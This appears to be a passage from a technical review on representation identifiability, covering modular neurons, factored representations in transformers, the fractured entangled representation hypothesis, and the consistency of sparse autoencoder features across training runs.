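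The opposing argument is that such assumptions concern a mixing function that nobody observes. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that limits on distortion are difficult to test. They also criticise an earlier theorem about contrastive learning, which trains a network to recognise two altered versions of the same image, because nobody can check the theorem's central assumption without the true factors.

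Good predictive performance is not enough to identify the representation. Sevetlidis (2026), in *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning*, considers a predictor made of an encoder h and a final stage c. If we append any quantity q(x) to the representation and c ignores it, every prediction stays the same, but the representation may now contain irrelevant or entangled information. Predictions therefore establish a property of the representation only if every admissible pair (h, c) that makes those predictions has the property.

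The theorem of Nelson and colleagues rules out this construction by requiring any change in a code to alter the output by at least a minimum amount. This supports the sceptics' point that the guarantee comes from the restriction and not from the data. It also shows that some restrictions are easy to impose. A researcher can choose the decoder and measure how orthogonal it is, so statistical identifiability depends largely on properties the researcher can check. Structural identifiability requires the same restriction to hold in the world.

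Data can sometimes count against the stronger assumption that the true process is orthogonal. Galperin and Köthe conjecture that orthogonal decoders with independent codes cannot fit every distribution. If they are right, a poor fit would be evidence against orthogonality. On CelebA, the strong penalty that gave the most stable features also gave the best fit to new images, so there was no such evidence there. But the penalty only encourages orthogonality, and a good fit would not prove that the true factors are orthogonal.

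Making orthogonality part of the definition avoids the need for proof but may exclude factors that people care about. In portraits, for instance, age and hair colour change the same pixels in the same direction when hair turns grey. An orthogonal representation cannot encode age and hair colour separately without redefining at least one of them.

Assumptions about paired samples and interventions are easier to defend because they describe what an experimenter did. Someone who photographs the same object under two lamps knows that its shape did not change. But they may not know everything that did change, so identifiability results that allow soft interventions with unknown targets are useful.

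## When do networks form modular features without being told to?

To separate the factors, most of the methods above add something to training, such as a penalty, a quantised code or pairs of related images. Most networks in use are trained only to perform a task, and their internal representation is a by-product. Some units in these networks still respond to a single property, as do some neurons in the brain, while others respond to a mixture.

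Researchers have given three different accounts of what networks learn when they are not explicitly trained to form modular features. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues) derives modular neurons from a need to save energy. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) reports that transformers, the networks behind most language models, represent independent factors separately. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) suspect that ordinary training leaves a network internally disorganised even when all its outputs are correct.

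### The cost of a mixed neuron

Dorrell and colleagues impose two constraints from biology. A neuron's activity cannot be negative, because firing rates cannot, and the network must keep its squared activities and squared weights small to save energy. ReLU units and weight decay have similar effects in artificial networks. In the simplest case, each neuron computes a weighted sum of the factors plus a constant bias, and a linear readout must recover the factors exactly.

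Take two uncorrelated factors z₁ and z₂, each with mean 0 and a range from −1 to 1. A mixed neuron with unit weights has activity c = z₁ + z₂ + b, where b must be just large enough to keep c from going negative. Its average squared activity is

Var(z₁) + Var(z₂) + b².

The total penalty for two separate neurons, z₁ + b₁ and z₂ + b₂, is Var(z₁) + Var(z₂) + b₁² + b₂². The variances cancel in the comparison, so only the squared biases matter. Each separate neuron needs a bias of 1, so the squared biases add up to 2.

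The bias of the mixed neuron depends on which combinations of values occur. If both factors sometimes reach −1 together, their sum falls to −2, so the mixed neuron needs a bias of 2 and its penalty is 4. Separate neurons then have a lower penalty. But if the sum never falls below −1.2, because the data contain no cases where both factors are very low, the mixed neuron needs a bias of only 1.2. Its penalty is then 1.44, which is lower than that of separate neurons. The penalties are equal when the lowest sum is −√2, or about −1.41.

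Correlation matters much less. It adds 2 Cov(z₁, z₂) to the mixed neuron's penalty, or subtracts it if the two weights have opposite signs. If all four extreme combinations occur, the bias is 2 for either choice of signs, so the penalty is at least 4 − 2|Cov(z₁, z₂)|. The covariance of two such factors is always below 1 in absolute value, so the penalty is more than 2. Even strongly correlated factors therefore get separate neurons, as long as every extreme combination occurs at least occasionally.

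The full theorem allows any weights and any number of factors, and gives a necessary and sufficient condition. For uncorrelated factors with the ranges above, the optimal representation is modular exactly when the tightest convex outline around the observations, plotted as points (z₁, z₂), contains the circle of radius 1 around the mean. With correlated factors, the circle becomes an ellipse. The joint range has to be only roughly rectangular, since its corners can be trimmed until the outline touches the circle. The line z₁ + z₂ = −1.2 passes 0.85 from the centre, so it cuts the circle, which agrees with the cost comparison.

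To test how sharp the condition is, Dorrell and colleagues built two data sets that differed by one point. With the point, the outline enclosed the ellipse and every neuron of the optimised autoencoder followed a single factor. Without it, some neurons followed more than one factor. Across many other data sets, the condition correctly predicted which representations would be modular, whereas the statistical dependence between the factors did not.

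A single data point can matter this much only because the theory requires perfect reconstruction. In another test, the data were the four corners of a square, one of which had a probability of 1%. When Dorrell and colleagues lowered the penalty for reconstruction errors, the network reconstructed the rare corner inaccurately and mixed the factors. In a real network, a combination of factors that almost never occurs may therefore have the same effect as one that is missing from the data.

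### Cutting corners in nonlinear networks

When factors are correlated, InfoM marks down even a code that depends on a single factor, because the code is also informative about the others. Conditional InfoM counts only what a code reveals about a factor once all the other factors are known:

Cₖᵢ = [I(z; cᵢ) − I(z₋ₖ; cᵢ)] / H(zₖ | z₋ₖ),

where z stands for all K factors together and z₋ₖ for all of them except zₖ. The rest of the calculation is the same as for InfoM, with Cₖᵢ in place of NMIₖᵢ. A code that depends on a single factor therefore gets full marks however strongly the factors are correlated. Like T-MEX, the score runs into trouble with the resistor circuit. If the other factors determine zₖ, the denominator H(zₖ | z₋ₖ) is zero.

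Dorrell and colleagues used this score on a network with 25 hidden ReLU units. Its input was an image of 81 pixels in nine regions, with a single pixel switched on. The network had to output the region and the pixel's place within it. When all 81 combinations of region and place were equally common, the hidden units split into two groups, one for each answer. Without the ReLU and the energy penalties, the units mixed the two answers even when the combinations were equally common.

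The experimenters next made the two answers dependent by removing combinations from one corner of the 9 × 9 table, removing combinations along its diagonals from the centre outwards, or duplicating those on a diagonal. For the same amount of statistical dependence, cutting the corner reduced conditional InfoM far more than the other two changes did. The threshold was less sharp than in the linear case, as removing a single corner combination was not enough to cause mixing. The general pattern also held for a nonlinear autoencoder with three factors and for the quantised autoencoder QLAE, trained on 12,288 rendered images with six factors.

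The theory may also explain two conflicting findings about grid cells, neurons in the entorhinal cortex that fire at regularly spaced locations as an animal moves. In one experiment, rewards stayed at fixed places throughout a day, and the cells' firing patterns warped towards them. In the other, periods of fixed and randomly placed rewards alternated, and the cells continued to encode only position. Reward and position were correlated in both experiments, but only the second allowed every combination of the two. In recurrent networks that Dorrell and colleagues trained on a similar task, neurons likewise stayed modular until the rewards were fixed in every room.

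Some apparent mixing may come from an incomplete list of factors. Dorrell and colleagues trained a network to track three objects with correlated positions, and each neuron came to follow one object. An analyst who knew about only two of the objects would classify the neurons for the third as mixed, because the third object's position is informative about both of the others. Conditional InfoM would not correct this error, because it can only condition on factors the analyst has listed.

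### Separate subspaces in transformers

Shai and colleagues tested whether a transformer discovers hidden parts in its data. They ran five random processes in parallel. At each step, three of the processes each emitted one of three symbols and the other two each emitted one of four, which gives 3³ × 4² = 432 combinations. Each combination had its own token number, and the transformer had to predict the next token from these numbers alone, so no single token showed that it had parts.

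To predict well, a model has to keep track of the hidden state of each process. In the simplest kind of process, this means keeping a probability for each possible state. With three states, two numbers are enough, because the probabilities sum to 1. A model of five such processes has two options:

- A joint representation treats every combination of states as a separate possibility. There are 3⁵ = 243 combinations, so it needs 242 dimensions.
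- A factored representation tracks each process separately, in 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions.

In general, N processes with d₁, …, d_N states need (d₁ × … × d_N) − 1 dimensions in the joint form and Σ(dₙ − 1) in the factored form. The factored form loses no information if the processes are conditionally independent, meaning that what a token reveals about one process does not depend on the state of another. Otherwise, it discards information about how their states are related.

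The trained transformer closely matched the factored prediction. At the start of training, about 100 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in its activations. This number fell to 11, compared with predictions of 10 for the factored form and 135 for the joint one. A linear regression also recovered the state of each process from the activations. The main model's activations had only 120 dimensions, too few for the full joint representation, but Shai and colleagues found similar results with 480.

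They then varied the symbols of one process while holding those of the other four fixed, and recorded which directions of activity changed. The five sets of directions had 14 dimensions when counted separately and 12 when combined, so they overlapped only slightly. The two main directions for each process were nearly perpendicular to those for the others. The separation began in the network's first step, which turns each token number into a list of numbers. Transformers also factored a chain of processes in which each process depended on those before it but conditional independence still held.

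Shai and colleagues also replaced some tokens with random ones. This breaks conditional independence, because a symbol that is implausible for one process suggests that the whole token is random and so uninformative about the other processes. The factored form then gives worse predictions. Yet at every noise level, the activations first collapsed to about ten dimensions within hundreds of training steps. With 20% random tokens they stayed near that number, and with more noise they later expanded.

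Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers are biased toward factored representations, even when these make predictions worse. The result fits that conclusion, but it may also arise because relations between the processes improve predictions only slightly, and gradient descent often learns small improvements last. Narrow recurrent networks matched the transformers, but wider ones supported the general finding less clearly, with variance spread more gradually over many dimensions.

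### Superposition and mixed neurons

A network can have modular subspaces even if none of its neurons is modular. In the rotated disc codes, for example, position and brightness have separate subspaces, but each code responds to both factors. The transformer experiment did not require the subspaces to line up with individual neurons.

Superposition is another reason why neurons respond to several things. Kumar and colleagues describe it as a way for a network to represent more features than it has neurons, with each neuron helping to represent several features. For example, two neurons can store three features if the features point in directions 120 degrees apart. When one feature is active with strength 1, measuring the activity along the three directions gives 1 for that feature and −0.5 for the other two, and a ReLU can set the negative values to zero. When two features are active, the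 measurement for each is 0.5 instead of 1. This therefore works well only if the features are rarely active together.

Mixed neurons thus have two possible causes, with different remedies. If the factors have perpendicular subspaces, a rotation can separate them completely. In superposition, there are more feature directions than dimensions, so the directions cannot all be perpendicular and no rotation will remove the interference. A network could also combine the two, packing many features into one subspace while keeping that subspace perpendicular to others.

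Shai and colleagues' experiment did not require superposition, because the factors needed only 10 dimensions and at least 120 were available. They expect large language models to use factored representations too, since representing many factors jointly would take an impossible number of dimensions. But if the factors outnumber the dimensions, even a factored representation cannot give each factor its own perpendicular subspace. Shai and colleagues also warn that overlap between directions is not always interference. Within the subspace of one process, overlap is meaningful because nearby activations represent similar predictions.

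### The fractured entangled representation hypothesis

Both of these accounts suggest that training can lead to orderly representations, but Kumar and colleagues propose that it usually doesn't. They call a representation fractured if the network handles one concept with several disconnected mechanisms, and entangled if mechanisms that should be independent affect each other. The opposite is a unified factored representation, which handles each regularity once and keeps independent mechanisms separate. Entanglement in this sense is close to a lack of modularity. Fracture is a little like a lack of compactness, but it concerns how the network computes a concept and not just how many codes represent it.

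Their evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A small neural network drew each picture, computing each pixel's hue, saturation and brightness from its horizontal and vertical coordinates and its distance from the centre. Visitors saw 15 pictures at a time and chose the parents of the next generation. An evolutionary algorithm then altered the networks' weights and gradually added neurons and connections. Visitors did not have to aim for a particular picture, but they eventually found a skull, a butterfly and an apple.

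Kumar and colleagues rewrote the evolved skull network as an ordinary layered network that performs the same computation. They then took a network of the same shape, started it from random weights, and trained it by gradient descent to draw the same skull. The two networks' outputs look identical. Since the only inputs are pixel coordinates, each neuron's activity can be displayed as a picture. In the evolved network, left–right symmetry appears in early layers, and some neurons correspond to the eyes, nose or mouth. In the trained network, most neurons show irregular patches, and symmetry appears only in the output.

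In the weight sweeps, which are the more telling test, Kumar and colleagues changed one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the evolved skull network, one weight opens and closes the mouth and another makes the skull wink. In the evolved apple network, one weight swings the stem from side to side. Changing one weight in the trained networks mostly distorts the picture. Where a weight controls something recognisable, such as the size of the apple, it also changes the stem. The published examples are a favourable selection for both kinds of network, though all the sweeps are available. People judged the results by eye, without a numerical score.

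The trained network might be orderly along directions other than single neurons, as the rotated disc codes are. Kumar and colleagues checked for this with principal component analysis, which made the trained network look only slightly more organised. They also changed several weights at once along random directions, and again the evolved skull changed coherently while the trained one did not. These checks make a simple rotation an unlikely explanation, but they don't rule out every change of basis.

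The comparison also does not show that gradient descent is the cause. Woolley and Stanley had earlier used the same evolutionary algorithm, without human guidance, to reproduce Picbreeder images as fixed targets, and the resulting networks were more bloated than the originals. Kumar and colleagues therefore suspect that the path to an image matters more than the algorithm. The skull's ancestors became symmetric long before they looked like a skull, so later features could build on that symmetry, whereas gradient descent fitted the network to the finished image from the start.

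### From one picture to large models

A small network trained on one picture may reveal little about a model trained on much of the internet. Fitting a picture of one skull doesn't require a network to represent symmetry as a general rule or mouth size as something that can vary, but fitting pictures of many different skulls might.

Kumar and colleagues reply that the picture maps the network's entire behaviour, rather than showing a single output. Each pixel is a separate input with its own correct answer, so a network that draws a perfect skull is like a model that answers every question correctly. This explains why perfect behaviour does not guarantee good internal structure. It does not show that large models have the same defect, because language models train on far more varied data, which could favour shared mechanisms.

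They concede that more data might unify a representation, but argue that fracture would remain wherever data are scarce, including at the frontiers of knowledge. As evidence from larger models, they report that GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials but failed every time with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. An image generator from 2025 could add an extra thumb to a man's hand but not to an ape's. They also cite studies of the internals of models that play the board game Othello or do arithmetic, which found collections of narrow rules instead of one general method.

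The studies of internal workings are better evidence than behaviour, which cannot settle the question. Kumar and colleagues count inconsistent answers as signs of fracture but allow that consistent answers may hide it. In *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II*, Thomas (2025) makes the related argument, without experiments, that representations can agree on all observed data and still respond differently to interventions.

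### Later tests

Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), an outside group, found in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* that gradient descent sometimes does better. They kept the sparse wiring of an evolved network, reset its other weights and retrained it, and some of the resulting neurons were symmetric. They also trained dense networks and repeatedly removed neurons whose activity closely matched that of another neuron in the same layer. This cut one network from 5,477 weights to 343 and left clearer, more symmetric features. Three standard pruning methods that kept the same number of weights scored zero on the group's test, so the choice of connections mattered as well as their number. The results were best at a particular depth, which differed between pictures.

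The score is the share of non-zero weights that one can disturb while an image-recognition model still identifies the picture's subject. It measures robustness more than modularity, since a weight with no effect on the picture would count toward it. The features that survived pruning are therefore more informative than the score.

Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, tried to get orderly representations by changing the training objective. Two of them, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, had helped propose the original hypothesis. The team trained a second network to compress the first network's activity through a very narrow bottleneck, and penalised the first network for activity that was hard to compress. Ordinary training on the butterfly again gave irregular neurons. With the penalty, many neurons became symmetric, though not with every random seed, and the network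 drew the butterfly's body slightly less accurately.

The same penalty helped a small transformer learn division modulo 97. With weight decay alone, the median run took 98,000 steps to solve problems it had not been trained on, and the best version of the penalty reduced this to 8,000. In some settings, a compressing network with fixed random weights also sped this up two to three times, so part of the benefit may come simply from having a low-dimensional bottleneck. Even without the penalty, all eight runs eventually solved the unseen problems. Sheppard and colleagues examined one of these runs in detail and found that its activity became highly regular, so ordinary training can reach an orderly solution to this task, though slowly.

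Lehman and Stanley also tested whether the difference matters in practice. In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), they retrained networks on one part of a picture, first towards a variation such as an open mouth and then back to the original. Over 30 of these cycles, the evolved networks kept the rest of the picture largely intact, while networks trained by gradient descent degraded it steadily. Both kinds degraded badly when the variation was an X painted on one side of the skull, which does not fit the evolved network's structure.

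Most of the variations came from changing a weight in the evolved network, which gave that network an advantage. Lehman and Stanley addressed this by using two targets made in an image-editing program. The evolved network still forgot less, although not every target they tried worked equally well. Adding spare neurons to the evolved networks increased forgetting, which supports the idea that structure matters, not just having a suitable weight.

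However, the test mainly detects entanglement. A network that computed the two halves of a face with entirely separate weights would be fractured, but retraining one half could not damage the other.

### Where the accounts conflict

The disagreement is most direct between Shai and colleagues, who present their findings as a reason for optimism about learned representations, and Kumar and colleagues, who question that optimism. But the experiments differ in almost every respect:

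| | Dorrell and colleagues | Shai and colleagues | Kumar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Many combinations of factor values | Sequences from five hidden processes | Every pixel of one picture |
| Where they look for separation | Single neurons | Subspaces of activity | Neurons and the effects of weights |
| Pressure beyond the task | No negative activity, low energy | None | None |

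Perpendicular subspaces show that a network stores information about different factors separately, but not that it computes similar things in the same way. Three of the five processes in the transformer experiment were of the same type, and a unified network might apply one shared rule to all three. The measurements of Shai and colleagues can't distinguish this from three separately learned rules, so a transformer that is factored in their sense could still be fractured.

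The energy theory and the transformer results are easier to reconcile. A ban on negative activity makes individual neurons special, because rotating the activities would usually make some of them negative. A transformer's residual stream has no such restriction, and Shai and colleagues trained without weight decay, so one should expect only separate subspaces. The factors can be correlated in both cases, but the energy theory requires their extreme combinations to occur, while a lossless factored prediction requires conditional independence.

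The skull experiment does not contradict the energy theory either. Its two coordinates form a perfect square, but the networks had no energy penalty, and many of their units could be negative. More importantly, properties such as mouth size never varied during training and became factors only when someone changed a weight and looked at the result. The energy theory is about the range of the factors, so it makes no prediction for a factor with only one value.

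Training one network to draw many skulls, with mouths and eyes that vary independently, would help compare the accounts. Kumar and colleagues suggested training on growing numbers of skulls to see whether the representation eventually becomes unified. The later picture experiments still trained each network on a single original image, so they don't show whether varied data would be enough.

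## Does feature extraction from a language model give a unique answer?

A network can keep its factors separate without giving each one its own neuron, so researchers who want to read single concepts from a trained language model usually have to extract them. Their most common tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network trained on the language model's activations while the language model stays unchanged. If the extracted features are the model's own units, a second SAE trained on the same activations should find the same features.

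### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE works on the activations at one place in the model, such as the 768 numbers that a layer of GPT-2 small passes on for each token. In the standard version, which Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, use as their baseline, the encoder turns an activation vector x into a list z, and the decoder turns z into a reconstruction x̂:

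z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each entry zᵢ is the strength of one feature. The ReLU sets negative values to zero, so most features are off for any given token. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and the decoder adds up the directions of the active features, weighted by their strengths. The full set of directions is the dictionary. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ zᵢ,

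where the second term, the L1 penalty, favours solutions with little total activity. The directions must have length 1, because otherwise the SAE could avoid the penalty by shrinking z and stretching the directions. A TopK SAE has no such penalty and instead keeps only the k largest entries of z.

The dictionary usually has many more features than the activations have dimensions. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs with up to 98,304 features on 768-dimensional activations from GPT-2, with about 44 features active on an average token. Linear ICA is also used to find meaningful axes, but it returns at most as many components as there are dimensions, which is too few if the model stores its concepts in superposition. An SAE requires no labels or retraining of the language model, but it assumes that the activations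 are sparse sums of fixed directions, one for each concept.

### Do a model's predictions fix its activations?

Two language models could make the same predictions from different activations. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, worked out how different the last layers can be. Most language models compute the probability of the next token y after a text x as

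p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)),

where f(x) is the last-layer representation of the text, g(y) is a learned vector for the token, and the sum runs over all tokens y′. Suppose a second model, with functions f* and g*, always gives the same probabilities. The sum cancels when we divide the probabilities of two tokens a and b, so

(g(a) − g(b))·f(x) = (g*(a) − g*(b))·f*(x).

If the representations have M dimensions, M pairs of tokens give M linear equations. If the M difference vectors are linearly independent in both models, the solution is f*(x) = A f(x), with the same invertible matrix A for every text. This diversity condition requires a vocabulary of at least M + 1 tokens, and language models have tens of thousands.

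The predictions don't constrain A any further, because replacing f by Af and g by (A⁻¹)ᵀg leaves every product f(x)·g(y) unchanged. For example, A can be a rotation like the one in the disc example. The theorem therefore determines the last layer only up to an invertible linear transformation, so it doesn't pick out any particular axes.

*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) drops the diversity condition and allows the two models to have different numbers of dimensions. If the token vectors differ only within a plane, for example, the part of f(x) perpendicular to that plane doesn't affect the predictions, and equivalent models can disagree on it. They still agree, up to an invertible linear map, on the part that does affect the predictions. This helps explain why linear patterns are so common in language models. If the step from "easy" to "easiest" is parallel to the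 step from "lucky" to "luckiest" in one model, then under suitable conditions it is parallel in every equivalent model.

A linear map keeps parallel steps parallel, but it can change lengths and angles, and the SAE's training loss depends on both. SAEs trained on two equivalent models could therefore learn different features, even though the models make the same predictions.

Researchers often train SAEs on earlier layers, which these theorems don't cover. Nelson and colleagues' theorem on agreement between training runs does apply if the later layers distort distances only slightly, but it too allows the runs' representations to differ by any rotation. All these results assume exactly equal outputs, but Nelson and colleagues cite work showing that two models can have almost the same predictions, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and still have dissimilar last layers.

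### When is a sparse decomposition unique?

Most tests of SAEs use a single language model, so every run has the same activations and any disagreement comes from the SAE. In principle, sparsity can then single out the axes, which prediction cannot do. *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (2011) calls a sparse coding unique if every other coding with at most k active features is the same up to order and scale. *Position* (2025), which argues that SAE research should prioritize consistency, names two requirements for uniqueness from this literature. The active features must occur in sufficiently diverse combinations, and the dictionary must meet a structural requirement such as the spark condition, under which no two different sets of k feature strengths give the same activation vector.

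The 2011 result also gives a number of random samples that is enough for uniqueness. With m features, k of them active at a time, and a probability of failure of at most β, it is

(k + 1)/β × (number of ways to choose k features from m).

For 100 features with two active at a time and β = 0.05, this is 297,000 samples. For 16,384 features with 64 active, it is more than 10¹⁸⁰. Far fewer samples may be enough in practice, but the theorem gives no usable guarantee for an SAE of ordinary size.

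Later theorems study settings closer to those of SAEs. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) covers the case where the number of features is unknown, by looking for the smallest set that fits. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that an SAE can fully recover the true features when sparsity is so extreme that almost every non-zero input contains only one feature. The proof also requires that no two feature directions have a positive inner product. At most 2d directions in a d-dimensional space can satisfy this, or 1,536 for GPT-2 small, so the theorem excludes the heavy superposition that SAEs are meant to undo.

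A fixed dictionary does not settle which features are active, either. Take three directions of length 1 in a plane, d₁, d₂ and d₃, at angles of 0, 60 and 120 degrees. Then d₂ = d₁ + d₃, so

2d₁ + d₃ = d₁ + d₂.

Both sides use two features. An L1 penalty would be lower for the right side, whose total activity is 2 instead of 3, but the loss of a TopK SAE with k = 2 would be the same for both.

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that some dictionaries always allow such alternatives and gives conditions that exclude them. Features that occur in the same activation vector, or in any two vectors from the data, must be close to perpendicular. The features must also occur in varied combinations and strengths, and the reconstruction error must be small. Two SAEs that meet these conditions nearly agree on both the dictionary and the active features,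 up to order and sign.

They tested several designs on Pythia-160M, with 4,096 features and 40 active at a time. The overlap in the table is the number of features active in both runs divided by the number active in either:

| SAE | Reconstruction error | Average cosine of matched directions | Overlap of active features |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| TopK by absolute value | 0.177 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
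| The same, with a penalty on features that are not perpendicular | 0.179 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| The same, with a multi-step encoder | 0.148 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

An overlap of 0.40 means that the two runs agree on roughly 23 of the 40 active features, and 0.63 means roughly 31. The improvement came from allowing negative strengths, so that one feature can stand for both a direction and its opposite. The penalty suggested by the theory lowered the overlap on this model, though it helped on a vision model. With the multi-step encoder, the overlap was 0.997 on simulated data generated from a fixed dictionary. On Pythia, the same encoder had the lowest overlap of the four, despite having the best reconstruction. The paper attributes this to the difficulty of training. Another possibility is that Pythia's activations are not sparse sums from any fixed dictionary.

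### Two runs on the same model

The best-known measurement of seed dependence comes from Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained TopK SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed for the initial weights.

Features have no natural order, so they must be matched before two runs can be compared. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. Paulo and Belrose applied it separately to the encoder's vectors and the decoder's directions. They counted a feature as shared only if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Such a match is far closer than chance in a space with hundreds of dimensions, but the two directions can still be up to about 46 degrees apart.

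Two SAEs with 131,000 features each, trained from different random seeds on a feedforward network inside Llama 3 8B, shared only about 30% of their features. Two with 32,000 features each, trained on Pythia-160M, shared 42%. Across nine Pythia SAEs with different seeds, about 35% of the features in one SAE had no match in any of the other eight.

Shared features were easier to describe on average, but some unshared ones were intelligible too. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity with a score of 0.87 out of 1. The feature it was paired with in the other run had a cosine similarity to it of only 0.10. A single run can therefore miss features that a researcher would consider meaningful.

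The overlap fell as Paulo and Belrose increased the number of features or the number active at once, and it rose with longer training. SAEs with an L1 penalty were more consistent than TopK SAEs, which fits the earlier finding by Braun and colleagues that their L1 SAEs for GPT-2 learned similar features from different seeds. When Braun and colleagues trained SAEs only to preserve the model's predictions, rather than to reconstruct its activations, the features differed greatly between seeds. Many different sets of features can therefore support nearly the same predictions.

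### Stable features and shared subspaces

An average overlap does not show which features disappear. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and 64 active at a time. For every feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a match, meaning a feature whose direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. They called a feature stable if it had a match in at least 95% of the other SAEs and unstable if it had one in at most 5%. About 52% of the features were stable and 10% unstable. These figures are not directly comparable with those of Paulo and Belrose, who also required the encoder vectors to match.

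The stable features carried most of the useful signal. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off random sets of stable features and sets of unstable features four times as large, to compensate for unstable features being active less often. Removing the stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's next-token predictions much more. Unstable features also tended to respond to superficial patterns. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11% for stable features.

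Gerasimov and colleagues argue that the unstable features lie in a subspace that stays the same from run to run, although each run gives different axes within it, so the features are not just noise. They reproduced this effect with 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost every time, but a feature in the plane reappeared with a probability of only about 0.25. The axes varied within a fixed plane, as they did in the rotated disc codes.

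In GPT-2 the subspace is much less compact. The unstable features effectively fill about 60% of the 768 dimensions, compared with 80% for the stable ones, and any two subspaces of that size overlap considerably. Better evidence is that a classifier trained to recognise unstable directions in one SAE worked almost as well on the others. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that every unstable feature arises this way.

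Their comparison of SAE types on the same layer suggests that consistency often comes at the expense of reconstruction:

| SAE type | Active features | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 0.83 | 81% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.89 | 52% | 10% |
| TopK, trained for several values of k at once | 64 | 0.88 | 72% | 3% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each feature) | 58 | 0.88 | 62% | 3% |

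Longer training helped only up to a point. With ten billion tokens, about 8% of the TopK features were still unstable.

Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, tried a simpler remedy, a small penalty on the SAE's squared weights. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M from three seeds and applied Paulo and Belrose's strict matching rule. The penalty raised the share of live features common to the runs from under 2% to about 35%.

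Much of this increase comes from a smaller denominator. At 40 active features, the penalty left only 1,699 of the 16,384 features alive, and the number of shared features rose from about 330 (2% of 16,384) to about 600 (35% of 1,699). Jedryszek and Crook suspect that the penalty mainly selects a suitable dictionary size and that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 features might do as well, but they did not test this.

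### Splitting and absorption

Changing the dictionary size also changes the features. In feature splitting, a larger SAE replaces a broad feature from a smaller SAE, such as "maths", with several narrower ones, such as "algebra" and "geometry".

A larger SAE can also do the opposite and merge separate properties. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can use six features, two of which are active for a blue square. A larger one can use nine, one for each combination, so that only one is active. The merged feature also lowers the L1 penalty. If "blue" and "square" have perpendicular directions of length 1, their sum has length √2, so the total activity falls from 2 to about 1.41 with no loss of accuracy. This happens even if colour and shape are independent factors.

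Absorption affects concepts that form a hierarchy. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a feature in an SAE for Gemma-2-2B that seemed to detect words starting with S. It did not activate on the word "short", although the model could spell that word. A feature for "short" was active instead, and its direction included a component for "starts with S". When Chanin and colleagues removed this component, switching the feature off no longer affected the model's spelling. Because "short" always starts with S, the SAE can merge the two concepts without losing information, and it then activates one feature where two would be more natural.

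Chanin and colleagues proved that absorption lowers the training loss in such a hierarchy, and they found it in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones. It was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. Absorption is a serious defect for anyone using a feature as a detector, because the feature's typical examples don't show which cases it misses.

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives both effects from a condition that every optimal dictionary must satisfy. For two features whose directions form an angle with cosine c, −c must lie between the smallest and largest normalized values that the second feature takes while the first is off. Normalizing a value means subtracting the second feature's overall mean and dividing by the distance from that mean to the feature's minimum.

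For two sparse, independent features, the results typically range from −1 to above 1, so any angle is possible. But suppose the first feature is "dog" and the second is "labrador". Whenever "dog" is off, "labrador" is off too, so the only result is −1. Then c must be 1, which means the two features have the same direction. An optimal dictionary therefore can't contain both a general feature and a special case of it. As in the energy theory of modular neurons, which combinations of values occur matters more than the correlation.

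Dorrell checked about 14 million pairs of features in an SAE for GPT-2 and found no violations of the condition on the kind of text it was trained on, but some on French, German and computer code. The condition applies to an ideal SAE with an L1 penalty, so it doesn't cover every SAE design. But it shows that a lack of hierarchy among SAE features isn't evidence that the language model lacks hierarchical concepts.

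Splitting also has no natural stopping point. Whenever two features are active together, a single feature in the direction of their weighted sum could give the same reconstruction with less total activity. With unlimited width, the best dictionary therefore has one feature for each distinct direction in the data after subtracting the SAE's bias.

### The model's own units, or one decomposition among many?

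SAE features can be interpreted as the units in which the model itself computes. Paulo and Belrose connect this interpretation with the hope of listing all of a model's features and so checking, for example, that it will never lie. They favour another interpretation, in which an SAE gives a useful way to divide up the activations, but other ways may be just as good.

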